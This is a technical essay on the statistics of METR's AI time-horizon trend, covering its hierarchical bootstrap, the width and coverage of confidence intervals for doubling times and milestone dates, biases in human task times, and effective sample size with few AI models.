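No interval around the line can show how well METR's tasks represent real work. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of problems from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix them, and the AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. On that evidence, a task that takes a contractor a month might take a maintainer one to four working days. If the milestone is a month of a maintainer's work rather than a contractor's, AI needs another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which take 10 to 18 months at the example's growth rate.

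This delay stays constant only if horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues found some support for that. They scored their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI models did worse on the messier tasks, but among tasks under an hour long, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16, and they estimate that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

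More recent evidence suggests slower growth on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, a gap of about five doublings, or nearly two years at the example's growth rate. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, so the gap would be widening. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a general capability index, so the size of the gap depends partly on that conversion.

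METR's November update included tasks that rely on judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America, AI models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

What a horizon measures may change as tasks get longer. Cotra argues that people can rarely divide an hour of debugging among several workers, but can often break a month-long project into shorter pieces. If AI agents could do the same, once they handled 80-hour tasks reliably they might make progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this would work completely. To the extent that it did, measured horizons would rise sharply beyond 80 hours, and the trend line would put the 167-hour milestone too late even if the AI models' underlying skills kept improving at the same rate.

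## Redrawing tasks, attempts and AI models: the hierarchical bootstrap

METR computes its published intervals with a bootstrap instead of the textbook formula. The bootstrap draws observations from the original data with replacement until it has a data set of the same size, so some observations appear several times and others are missing. It refits the trend to thousands of these data sets, and the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval.

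An interval's meaning depends on what the analyst redraws. METR redraws tasks and attempts for its trend intervals but keeps the same AI models. The intervals therefore show how much the growth rate might change with a new set of tasks, but not with a different set of AI models.

### The procedure step by step

METR's tasks belong to families, which are groups of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. The larger suite introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families, and each AI model attempts each task about eight times. A hierarchical bootstrap follows this structure from the top down. One replicate, or round, goes like this:

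1. Draw 79 families from the 79, with replacement. On average this leaves out 29 of them.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement, as many as the family contains.
3. For each AI model and each drawn task, draw eight attempts from the original eight, again with replacement.
4. Recompute the weight of each task, which is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family.
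5. Refit each AI model's success curve and read off its time horizon.
6. Refit the trend line to the new horizons and record its doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues ran 10,000 replicates. When the resulting doubling times are sorted, the 250th and 9,750th are the ends of a 95% interval. To get an interval for a single AI model's horizon, the analyst skips the sixth step and sorts that model's horizons instead.

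The weights keep large families from dominating the fit. Families contain from one to about 20 tasks. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the family counts as much as four tasks that are each alone in their family.

An early version of METR's code left out the fourth step. Kwa and colleagues included the repair as a task in their small test on METR's own code. A maintainer fixed the code in 20 minutes. An outside contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes, and three AI models failed in all 15 of their attempts. According to METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, the procedure now recomputes the weights in every replicate.

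### Why families come first

A simpler bootstrap would pool all the attempts and redraw from the pool. Its intervals would be far too narrow, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI model at one task would be all successes or all failures, compared with the 83% observed in METR's data.

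Tasks in the same family also resemble each other. An AI model that can fill in a small crossword can often fill in a larger one, so the second success adds little information.

Treating related results as independent can make an interval much too narrow. Eight attempts at each of 228 tasks make 1,824 results per AI model. If every attempt within a family always had the same outcome, those results would contain only 79 independent pieces of information, and an analyst who treated all 1,824 as independent would get an interval for the success rate that was too narrow by a factor of almost five. The real results are less correlated than that, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate the correlation separately. When a replicate leaves out a family, it leaves out all of that family's tasks and attempts, so the spread of the replicates reflects how correlated the results within a family are.

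Nguyen and Fithian also treated the family as the unit of observation when they compared success curves, and based their intervals on 79 families.

The high share of unanimous results also means that the third step adds little. Redrawing eight attempts from eight successes always gives eight successes, so this step never changes the result for 83% of the pairs of AI model and task. Nearly all the variation between replicates must come from the choice of families and tasks.

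### One task draw or many

Each replicate can use the same redrawn tasks for all the AI models, or redraw the tasks separately for each model. The choice does not affect the interval for a single model's horizon, but it does affect the interval for the trend.

Kwa and colleagues write that errors in the horizons are "highly correlated between models", because a draw of easy tasks raises every AI model's horizon. The bootstrap reproduces this correlation only if the AI models share a draw of tasks, so the trend interval presumably uses one draw per replicate for all of them. METR's March note says that the bootstrap runs independently for each AI model, but that applies to the intervals for single horizons.

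The width of METR's interval also suggests a shared draw. If each AI model in the seven-model example had its own draw, with errors as large as METR's published intervals imply, the errors would partly cancel, and the 95% interval for the doubling time would be about 113 to 155 days. METR's series since 2023 includes more AI models, which should narrow the interval further, but METR's actual interval is wider, at 107 to 161 days.

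This is probably because each horizon depends mostly on tasks of a similar length. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes depends on tasks that take people a few minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's depends on tasks that take hours. If a replicate contains unusually easy long tasks, the horizons of all the 2025 AI models rise together and GPT-4's hardly changes, which makes the line steeper.

### The intervals for single AI models

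METR's January 2026 release gives horizons on both the original suite of 170 tasks and the larger one. The figures below are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| AI model | First suite | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
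| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

In most of these intervals, the upper limit is three to five times the lower limit. The exception is Claude Opus 4.5 on the first suite, where the ratio is more than 11. That suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. When an AI model completes many of the longest tasks, it is hard to estimate how much longer tasks would have to be before it failed half of them, so the upper limit is far from the estimate. The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the model's upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

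Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months later, and the upper end of its interval on the same larger suite was again about 12 times the lower end.

A few tasks can largely determine a horizon of this length. In its March note, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the 34 tasks whose contents are public, to check whether the AI model had an advantage on them. The horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of them, while its predecessor succeeded in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how noisy a horizon is when it rests on so few tasks. A bootstrap replicate that omits several of these problems produces the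 same kind of drop.

### The intervals for doubling times

The same procedure gives the intervals for the trend.

| Period and suite | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original paper | 207 | 166 to 240 |
| Since 2019, first suite | 196 | 162 to 223 |
| Since 2019, larger suite | 196 | None published |
| Since 2023, first suite | 165 | 129 to 211 |
| Since 2023, larger suite | 131 | 107 to 161 |
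| Since 2024, first suite | 109 | None published |
| Since 2024, larger suite | 89 | None published |

The trend since 2019 on the larger suite combines results from both suites, because METR took the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from the first. The two fastest doubling times also have no intervals, although they come from the shortest periods, where intervals matter most.

Replacing the task suite partly tested these intervals. METR says they represent the chance of getting the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks. However, 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks were also in the first suite, though METR had revised 53 of those 155. The estimates should therefore have moved less than the intervals allow.

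Some estimates moved further. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, only two days above the bottom of the first suite's interval. GPT-4 1106's horizon fell to 3.6 minutes, below the old lower limit of 4.0. Of the seven AI models with published figures on both suites, it was the only one whose new horizon fell outside its old interval. One in seven is still more than a 95% interval should allow, and misses should be even rarer when the suites share so many tasks.

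METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A bootstrap can't account for this, because it only redraws tasks already in the suite. Its intervals assume that new tasks would come from the same pool as the old ones, but METR chose its additions without a rigid rule for what belonged in that pool.

### Why the trend interval can be so narrow

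METR's interval of 107 to 161 days is about half as wide as the seven-model example's interval of 96 to 206 days. This is partly because METR uses more AI models and partly because its interval doesn't account for the models' scatter around the trend line.

If METR had a million tasks, redrawing them would barely change any horizon, and the bootstrap interval for the doubling time would shrink to almost nothing. But the seven AI models would still lie well above or below the trend line, and a different seven would give a different slope.

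Noise from tasks and attempts accounts for at most about a quarter of that scatter, measured as variance. METR's published intervals imply a standard error of 0.4 to 0.6 doublings for each horizon in the example. The squares of these standard errors average 0.24, compared with a residual variance of 0.92. The rest of the scatter must come from real differences between AI models or from a trend that isn't straight.

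A forecast should account for the scatter. It assumes that some steady process produced the past releases and will produce future ones, and a few releases show the rate of that process only roughly. GPT-4 could have come out six months later, or been somewhat less capable. Without GPT-4, the example's doubling time is 104 days, which is outside METR's interval. An analyst who only wants to know how fast the frontier AI models of a given period improved can arguably leave the scatter out. Those models are a complete list, not a sample, so the only uncertainty is in measuring them, and METR's interval covers that.

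The opposite mistake is to use these intervals for questions where the choice of tasks doesn't matter. When METR moved to new evaluation software in January 2026, it ran five AI models on the same tasks with the old and new systems. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes (interval 4.2 to 18.1) with the old system and 6.0 minutes (2.8 to 12.4) with the new one. A task-by-task comparison of the scores found a statistically significant difference for GPT-4o, and another for o3, even though GPT-4o's two intervals overlap so much that the difference between its horizons looks like noise.

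The intervals are wide because a new set of tasks could be easier or harder. Both systems faced the same tasks, so that uncertainty cancels when we compare them. The same reasoning applies to two AI models measured on one suite, so overlapping intervals don't show that their abilities are equal.

### Perturbing the one-month date

Kwa and colleagues redrew AI models in one analysis, their forecast of when AI will reach a one-month time horizon. They show several sources of error in separate rows of a chart, with 10,000 random changes to the data for each row.

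| Row | What varies |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Which tasks are in the suite |
| Runs | Which attempts count |
| AI models | Which AI models the line is fitted to |
| Weighting and regularisation | Ten combinations of settings, with and without the family weights, and with different penalties on steep success curves |
| Baseline noise | The human time of every task, multiplied by a random factor |

They explain that their 80% range, mid-2028 to mid-2030, is only about two years wide because the analysis gives a low probability to growth much slower than one doubling every eight months. Eight months is 243 days, just above the upper limit of their 95% interval for the doubling time.

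That range understates how much the choice of years matters. If progress follows the faster 2024–2025 trend, which rests on only seven frontier AI models, Kwa and colleagues' median estimate is 2027 or even late 2026, before the 80% range for the full series begins.

Redrawing AI models makes the forecast's uncertainty include their scatter around the trend. Drawing 12 AI models from 12 with replacement leaves out about four on average, so the slope depends on which ones remain. With so few points, the method tends to understate the uncertainty, but the textbook formula gives a rough estimate of how much uncertainty the scatter should add.

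For the original series, Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96. With 12 AI models, that implies a 95% margin of at most 14% on either side of the growth rate. Redrawing tasks and attempts gives a margin of about 19%. Because independent errors add as squares, the two margins combine to about 24%.

| Series | Tasks and attempts | Scatter of AI models | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original series, 2019 to 2025 | 19% | 14% | 24% |
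| Seven-model example, since 2023 | 20% | 37% | 42% |

The first figure in the second row comes from METR's own interval since 2023, so it is only approximate for the seven AI models. The totals are slightly too high because the scatter already includes some measurement noise.

The larger source of error differs between the two series. Over six years, the line rises so much that the scatter hardly affects its slope, and the choice of tasks matters more. Over less than three years, with seven AI models, the scatter contributes almost twice as much error as the choice of tasks. An interval from redrawing only tasks and attempts is therefore a reasonable first approximation for the long trend, but much too narrow for the recent trends that forecasters now prefer.

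In the seven-model example, a margin of 42% widens the interval from 96 to 206 days to about 92 to 225 days. At the slow end, the 8.31 doublings needed to reach a one-month horizon would take about five months longer than with the scatter alone.

### Uncertainty in the human times

The hierarchical bootstrap treats each task's human time as exact, but many of these times are rough. METR estimated in its March note that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but some tasks have no usable attempts, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those. About 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four. Tasks with these estimates make up 29% of the larger suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian, compared with 12% of the original one.

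The baseline-noise row in the one-month analysis covers part of this problem. It gives each task its own random error, so most of the errors cancel across the suite. It does not cover an error that many tasks share.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 went further by estimating the horizons and the trend with three things that METR's method ignores: failed human attempts, the uncertainty of an average based on few attempts, and how rough the estimates are for tasks that no one completed. The intervals for the horizons became 14% wider, while the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant.

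Because independent errors add as squares, a widening of 14% corresponds to a new source of error a little over half as large as the existing ones combined. The choice of tasks is still the larger source of error, which agrees with METR's view that it is the main source of uncertainty in the horizons.

Noise in the human times can also bias the estimates, and a wider interval does not correct for that. The tasks with the longest estimated lengths are more likely than the others to be overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the most capable AI models, which depend on the longest tasks. In its March note, METR tried to measure the effect by adding noise to the human times, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggests that correcting for the noise would lower the horizons of frontier AI models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out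 any reduction from zero to 60%. The horizons of older AI models depend on shorter tasks, so this bias would also make the estimated growth rate too high.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and on the longer tasks people often fail more than half the time. Those who succeed are probably faster than average, which makes the tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues warn that they could therefore underestimate the pace of improvement.

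The same would happen if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals. ErnestScribbler says this is the only bias that could change the doubling time but that the reanalysis could not test, and has asked METR for the data to check it.

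## How the bootstrap behaves with fewer than twenty points

METR's trend intervals leave out the scatter among AI models. To include it, an analyst has to bootstrap the trend line by resampling the points on the chart. The choice of bootstrap makes little difference with hundreds of points, but with seven or twelve, the most common kind of bootstrap interval is too narrow and the alternatives can disagree widely.

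### Redrawing points and redrawing residuals

The simpler method redraws whole points. In the seven-model example, the analyst draws seven AI models with replacement, keeps each one's date and horizon together, fits a line and records its slope. A redraw might contain GPT-5 three times and GPT-4 not at all.

The other method redraws residuals. The analyst keeps the seven release dates and the fitted line, and gives each date a new horizon equal to the line's value plus a residual picked at random from the seven. For example, GPT-4's date might receive GPT-4o's residual of −1.54 doublings, which would make its horizon 31 seconds instead of 3.5 minutes. The analyst then fits a new line to the seven new horizons.

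With either method, the analyst repeats the redraw many times and takes the middle 95% of the slopes, called the percentile interval. *Bootstrap confidence intervals* (Carpenter and Bithell, 2000) reports that most practitioners suggest 1,000 to 2,000 redraws.

Freedman (1981), in *Bootstrapping Regression Models*, proved that each of the two methods works in large samples if it matches the process that produced the data. Redrawing residuals is right when the horizontal positions are fixed and the errors all come from one distribution, as when a laboratory weighs known standards. If each point is instead a random draw from a population, and the size of the errors may depend on the horizontal position, the right method is to redraw whole points. Redrawing residuals would erase that dependence.

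No experimenter set the release dates, and they are not a random sample either. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, argues that an analyst may hold them fixed anyway. The textbook standard error also treats them as fixed, because the precision of the slope estimate depends on the spread of the observed dates.

Fox and Weisberg (2018) caution in *Bootstrapping Regression Models in R* that shuffling residuals among the dates gives the errors the same distribution at every date, so any curvature, outliers or unequal spread in the original data disappear from the redrawn data. They suggest that resampling whole points may be better even when the dates are fixed.

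Redrawing residuals can hide a change in their size over time. In the example, the typical residual is 1.2 doublings for the three AI models released before 2025 and 0.3 for the four released in 2025, but redrawing scatters the large early errors over the whole period. With only seven points, we can't tell whether horizons became more regular or a straight line fits the early years badly.

### Why percentile intervals are too narrow

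A least-squares line passes closer to its own data points than the true line does, so the residuals are smaller on average than the true errors. The textbook formula corrects for this by dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − 2, which gives a spread of 0.96 doublings in the example. The bootstrap draws from the uncorrected residuals, whose spread is √(4.60 / 7), or 0.81 doublings. Hesterberg calls this underestimate narrowness bias. For a straight line, it multiplies the interval's width by √((n − 2)/n), which is 0.85 for seven points.

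The bootstrap interval's multiplier is also too small. Each redrawn slope is the original slope plus a weighted sum of seven redrawn residuals, so the redrawn slopes are roughly normally distributed, and the middle 95% extends about 1.96 standard deviations on each side. The t interval uses 2.57 because the true scatter is unknown and the seven residuals may understate it. The bootstrap makes no allowance for this, because every redraw takes its errors from those same residuals.

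Together the two shortfalls give an approximate formula for the residual-bootstrap percentile interval:

b ± 1.96 · √((n − 2)/n) · s/√S

Here b is the estimated growth rate, s is the residual spread with the n − 2 divisor and S is the sum of squared deviations of the dates. Let β be the true growth rate. If the errors are independent, normal and equally spread, the ratio (b − β)/(s/√S) follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The interval contains β whenever that ratio lies within 1.96 · √((n − 2)/n) of zero, so

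coverage ≈ P( |t| < 1.96 · √((n − 2)/n) ), with n − 2 degrees of freedom

For seven points the limit is 1.66, and a t variable with five degrees of freedom lies within it 84% of the time.

| Points | Multiplier in effect | t multiplier | Width relative to the t interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 4.30 | 32% | 70% |
| 7 | 1.66 | 2.57 | 64% | 84% |
| 12 | 1.79 | 2.23 | 80% | 90% |
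| 20 | 1.86 | 2.10 | 88% | 92% |

In the example, the percentile interval for the doubling time is about 106 to 171 days, compared with 96 to 206 for the t interval. A nominal 95% percentile interval like this one misses the true growth rate about 16% of the time, instead of 5%.

Hesterberg makes the same calculation for a sample average, where the fit uses one degree of freedom instead of two. The interval should miss 2.5% of the time on each side, but it misses 7.7% of the time with five observations, 4.8% with ten and 3.6% with twenty. He remarks that people use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, which is backwards for percentile intervals.

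### When one AI model fixes the slope

A redraw of seven AI models has a (6/7)⁷, or 34%, chance of missing any given one. On average, it therefore contains only 4.6 different AI models.

How often a redraw includes a point matters most for points far from the centre of the data, such as GPT-4. Leaving GPT-4 out shortens the doubling time from 131 days to 104. It also nearly halves S, from 5.86 to 3.00, so the remaining dates fix the slope less firmly. Counting GPT-4 twice gives 141 days, while leaving out any one of the other points gives between 130 and 137. Much of the variation between redraws therefore comes from how often GPT-4 is drawn. Claude Opus 4.5, at the other end of the chart, also has a lot of leverage, but it lies so close to the line that dropping it hardly changes the slope.

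Both GPT-4 and GPT-4 1106 are missing from 9% of redraws. The remaining five AI models give a doubling time of 90 days when each appears once. Because these redraws make up far more than 2.5% of the total, they largely determine the fast end of the percentile interval, which is somewhat below 90 days. The fast end of the t interval is 96 days. Redrawing whole points can therefore make the interval extend too far on one side, even though percentile intervals are generally too narrow.

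Four AI models give only 256 equally likely redraws, so the interval can be computed exactly. One redraw in 64 contains the same AI model four times, so its slope is undefined. About a third contain exactly two different AI models, and the fitted line passes through both. Any least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of points, so no redraw can be steeper than the steepest pair or flatter than the flattest. Each pair makes up 5.5% of the redraws, more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the limits of the percentile interval are the slopes of the steepest and flattest pairs.

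Among the four AI models of 2025, the steepest pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, implies a doubling time of 50 days. The flattest pair, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, implies 188 days. The t interval for the same data is 66 to 688 days.

An interval built this way misses the true growth rate only if the slopes from every pair are all too high or all too low. That requires the four errors to rise at every step from the first AI model to the last, or to fall at every step. If the errors are independent and come from one distribution, 2 of their 24 possible orderings do this, so the coverage is 92%. Coverage with redrawn residuals is only 70%. The difference arises because the extreme slopes of two-point redraws happen to make up for most of the missing width.

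The compensation fails with three AI models. Two of the six possible orderings make the interval miss the true value, so coverage drops to 67%. Resampling the last three AI models of 2025 gives a bootstrap interval of 137 to 188 days for the doubling time, but the t interval for the same three models includes zero growth.

### Corrections and their costs

The easiest fix is to enlarge the residuals before redrawing them. The software that Fox and Weisberg describe divides each residual by √(1 − h), where h is the point's leverage, and then recentres them. GPT-4's residual grows from 1.20 doublings to 1.81 before recentring, because the point's high leverage had pulled the fitted line towards it. Rescaling corrects the residuals' spread, which was too small, but leaves the multiplier at 1.96, so coverage rises only to about 89%. A parametric bootstrap, which draws normal errors with the corrected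 spread, has the same effect.

Alternatively, the analyst can keep the ordinary residuals and multiply the standard deviation of the bootstrap slopes by 2.57. This corrects the multiplier, but the interval still tends to be too narrow.

| Method | Doubling time in the example (days) | Coverage with normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile, ordinary residuals | 106 to 171 | 84% |
| Percentile, enlarged residuals | 101 to 185 | About 89% |
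| t multiplier with bootstrap standard error | 100 to 189 | 92% |
| Plain t interval | 96 to 206 | 95% |

Hesterberg proposes an expanded percentile interval, which corrects both shortfalls by using more extreme percentiles. His formula, adapted to a line through seven points, replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the 0.12th and 99.88th. Only about 12 of 10,000 redrawn slopes lie beyond each of these limits, so stable limits require many more redraws. With four points, the formula requires a tail probability below one in a billion, but only 256 different redraws exist.

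The bootstrap-t, or studentised bootstrap, replaces the multiplier taken from a table with one estimated from the data:

1. For each redraw, compute the slope b\* and its own standard error SE\*.
2. Record T\* = (b\* − b)/SE\*, the redrawn slope's distance from the original slope in standard errors.
3. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of T\*, called q₁ and q₂.
4. Take the interval from b − q₂ · SE to b − q₁ · SE, where SE is the original standard error, 0.40 in the example.

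Some redraws have small residuals, which make SE\* small and T\* large. The percentiles of T\* therefore include the uncertainty about the scatter that an ordinary percentile interval ignores. Hall (1989), in *Unusual Properties of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals in Regression Problems*, proved that the coverage error of a two-sided bootstrap-t interval for a slope shrinks in proportion to 1/n². In most problems, the error of a two-sided bootstrap interval shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. Doubling the number of points would therefore cut the error for a slope to a quarter instead of a half.

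Hall's result describes what happens as samples grow, so it gives no coverage figure for seven points. In very small samples, the denominator SE\* can be zero, which leaves T\* undefined. With four AI models, this happens when a redraw picks the same residual four times, as one in 64 does, because the redrawn points then lie exactly on a line.

Bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) intervals adjust the percentiles for lopsidedness. One correction depends on the share of redrawn slopes below the original slope. The other, the acceleration, comes from refitting the line with each AI model left out in turn. In the example the acceleration is −0.12, which on its own would replace the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the 0.5th and the 94th, moving the interval towards slower growth. Almost all of that adjustment comes from GPT-4. Hesterberg points out that BCa also makes no allowance for narrowness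 bias or the unknown scatter, which are the main small-sample problems.

The wild bootstrap deals with unequal spread. It grew out of a method of resampling residuals that Wu proposed in *Jackknife, Bootstrap and Other Resampling Methods in Regression Analysis* (1986). The analyst multiplies each residual by +1 or −1 at random but keeps it at its own date, so large early errors stay early.

With seven AI models, there are only 128 ways to assign signs to the residuals. GPT-4's residual moves the growth rate up or down by 0.32 doublings per year, almost as much as the other six can when their effects are all in the same direction. The slopes therefore form two clusters, one for each sign of GPT-4's residual. The percentile interval for the doubling time runs from about 108 to 165 days, even narrower than the one from shuffled residuals, so the method also needs enlarged residuals or a bootstrap-t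 step.

The plain t interval needs no simulation, but seven residuals provide almost no check on its assumptions. The bootstrap can't supply the missing information, because it estimates the shape of the errors from the same seven residuals.

### What published simulations found

Hesterberg tested several intervals for an average, using 10,000 simulated samples for most sample sizes, the smallest of which was five observations. With normal data, percentile intervals did poorly in small samples, while the t interval and the bootstrap-t both did very well. The expanded percentile interval was much better than the ordinary one but still poor with five observations.

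With strongly skewed data, every method's intervals missed the true value too often on one side. The calculated sample size needed to bring the miss rate on each side within a tenth of the intended 2.5% was 101 for the bootstrap-t, 2,383 for the percentile interval and 4,815 for the t interval. But for samples of up to 34, the t interval was more accurate than the percentile interval.

Skewed errors should matter less for a growth rate than for an average. Hall attributes the bootstrap-t's accuracy for slopes to a symmetry in the calculation. An error at an early date moves the slope in the opposite direction from the same error at a late date, so the skewness tends to cancel. In the example, the residuals have a skewness of −0.52 (a symmetric distribution has zero). The redrawn slopes have a skewness of only 0.09, whereas the average of seven such residuals would have −0.20. This favours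 the plain t interval for a growth rate, even when the errors are not quite normal.

In other simulations, too, the t interval mostly does as well as or better than the bootstrap in small samples. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared it with three bootstrap methods, including percentile and BCa, for averages of nine image-segmentation scores. With ten observations, the t interval had significantly better coverage in every comparison. With 25 and 50, its advantage over BCa was significant only in some cases, and in larger samples it disappeared. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) likewise reports that bootstrap intervals do worse than classical ones in small samples and about the same in large ones.

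The evidence on more complicated quantities is more favorable to the bootstrap. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024), a review of simulation studies, found few cases in which a standard interval beat the best bootstrap. Two of these involved small samples. For correlations in normal data, BCa intervals had coverage of about 94% with ten observations and 93% with twenty, while the standard interval was close to 95%. For elasticities, with samples of 13 and 15, intervals based on Fieller's method and on a Taylor series (the delta method) were slightly better than BCa and percentile intervals. These shortfalls are modest, and smaller than the one calculated above for percentile intervals on seven points.

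The bootstrap-t has the best record among bootstrap methods. *Bootstrap confidence intervals* (Justus, Rodrigues and Sousa, 2024) compared five methods, some of them on autocorrelated data, and the bootstrap-t had the best coverage. The Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the observations random weights instead of redrawing them, produced the shortest intervals. In a small sample, a short interval is usually a sign that the method covers the true value less often than it should.

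Related observations make the effective sample smaller still. In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) warn that when data fall into only five to thirty clusters, such as workers grouped by state, standard tests can reject true hypotheses too often, so the matching confidence intervals can be too narrow. They tested versions of the bootstrap-t that redraw at the cluster level. If AI models from one developer share errors, a trend through twelve AI models may rest on only three or four clusters, fewer than the five at the bottom of that range.

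### From growth rates to doubling times and dates

Forecasters usually quote the doubling time, which is the reciprocal of the growth rate. Carpenter and Bithell call an interval "transformation respecting" if converting its limits gives the same answer as bootstrapping the converted quantity. Percentile, expanded percentile and BCa intervals all have this property as long as every redrawn slope is positive. Taking reciprocals then only reverses the order of the slopes, so the 2.5th percentile of the growth rates becomes the 97.5th percentile of the doubling times. Coverage doesn't change either, so if the growth-rate interval contains the true value 84% of the time, the doubling-time interval does too.

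The basic bootstrap, also called the reverse percentile method, lacks this property. It flips the percentile interval around the estimate, so a limit 40 days above the estimate becomes a limit 40 days below it. It gives about 106 to 171 days when applied to the example's growth rates and then converted to doubling times, but 91 to 156 days when applied directly to the doubling times from the same redraws. Hesterberg advises against using the method in practice.

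Intervals that add and subtract a multiple of a standard error have the same difficulty, and the bootstrap-t has a milder form of it. These methods work better on the growth rate because, with fixed dates and equal scatter, its standard error doesn't depend on how fast the trend is growing. The standard error of a doubling time increases with the square of the doubling time. An analyst should therefore compute the interval for the growth rate, then convert its limits to doubling times.

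The bootstrap-t is especially accurate for slopes, but a milestone date also depends on the height of the line. Hall shows that the coverage error for the height at a given date shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, more slowly than for the slope. The bootstrap that redraws Fieller's T statistic is a bootstrap-t for the date, so it doesn't have the extra accuracy found for slopes.

Percentile intervals for the date are too narrow for the same reasons as those for the slope. If the analyst redraws residuals in the seven-model example and records when each refitted line reaches 167 hours, the middle 95% of the dates runs from February 2027 to September 2028. Fieller's method would give the same limits with a multiplier of 1.66 instead of 2.57, so their coverage is again about 84%. Fieller's 95% interval ends about nine months later.

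Redrawing whole points can hide how weakly a small data set limits the milestone date. In a series of frontier AI models, each one scored higher than those before it, so every pair of points has a positive slope. Every redraw that contains at least two different AI models therefore gives a rising line that eventually reaches the milestone, and the percentile interval always has a latest date, however few the points. For the four AI models of 2025, the percentile interval runs from March 2026 to June 2028, while Fieller's interval extends to December 2036. For the last three, the percentile interval spans nine months, from September 2027 to June 2028, although Fieller's method finds no latest date.

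## How many independent observations there are

The t interval of 96 to 206 days for the doubling time assumes that the seven AI models' deviations from the trend line are independent. If the deviations are correlated, they may carry less information than seven independent ones would. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. It depends on the quantity being estimated, so the same seven models can count as fewer than five observations for the height of the trend and as all seven for its slope.

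### What frontier AI models have in common

METR gives every AI model the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared the success rates of pairs of models across these tasks and found an average correlation of 0.71. Much of this correlation is expected, because every model does better on short tasks than on long ones. To remove that effect, they took each success rate, subtracted the rate predicted from the task's length and the model's horizon, and divided the difference by the predicted rate. The average correlation between these "excess" success rates was 0.38.

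Some tasks are therefore harder for AI models in general than their length suggests. Two of the hardest for their length involved guessing a hidden function when every query had a cost. The messiness score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in excess success between tasks.

Successive AI models from one developer also have a lot in common, including staff, training data and methods. GPT-4 1106, an update of GPT-4, had almost the same horizon as the original.

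Training advances also spread between developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, notes that every AI model to push the frontier on that scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. In the seven-model example, only the four AI models from 2025 are reasoning models. The jump from 5 minutes to 60 may therefore reflect one advance that several developers adopted, which would make the four high scores of 2025 closer to one independent observation than to four. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that training AI models to act as agents could have been a one-time boost, in which case growth will slow once developers have used up the easy gains.

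### An error that all AI models share

Suppose that each AI model's error has variance σ² and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average of n such errors has variance (σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Independent errors would need a sample of this size to give the same variance:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.38, seven AI models would be worth 2.1 independent ones, and even hundreds would be worth no more than 2.6.

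But 0.38 is a correlation between task results, so it applies only to the error from the choice of tasks. In the example, task and attempt noise has a variance of about 0.24 per horizon. If all seven AI models share 38% of that variance, the shared part is 0.09, compared with 0.92 for the scatter of individual AI models around the line. The correlation between the AI models' total deviations is then about 0.09, and the seven AI models give about as much information about the height of the trend as 4.5 independent ones would.

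The growth rate does not lose precision in this way. Write each AI model's error as u + vᵢ, where u is the shared part and vᵢ is its own. The error in the least-squares slope is

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(u + vᵢ) / S

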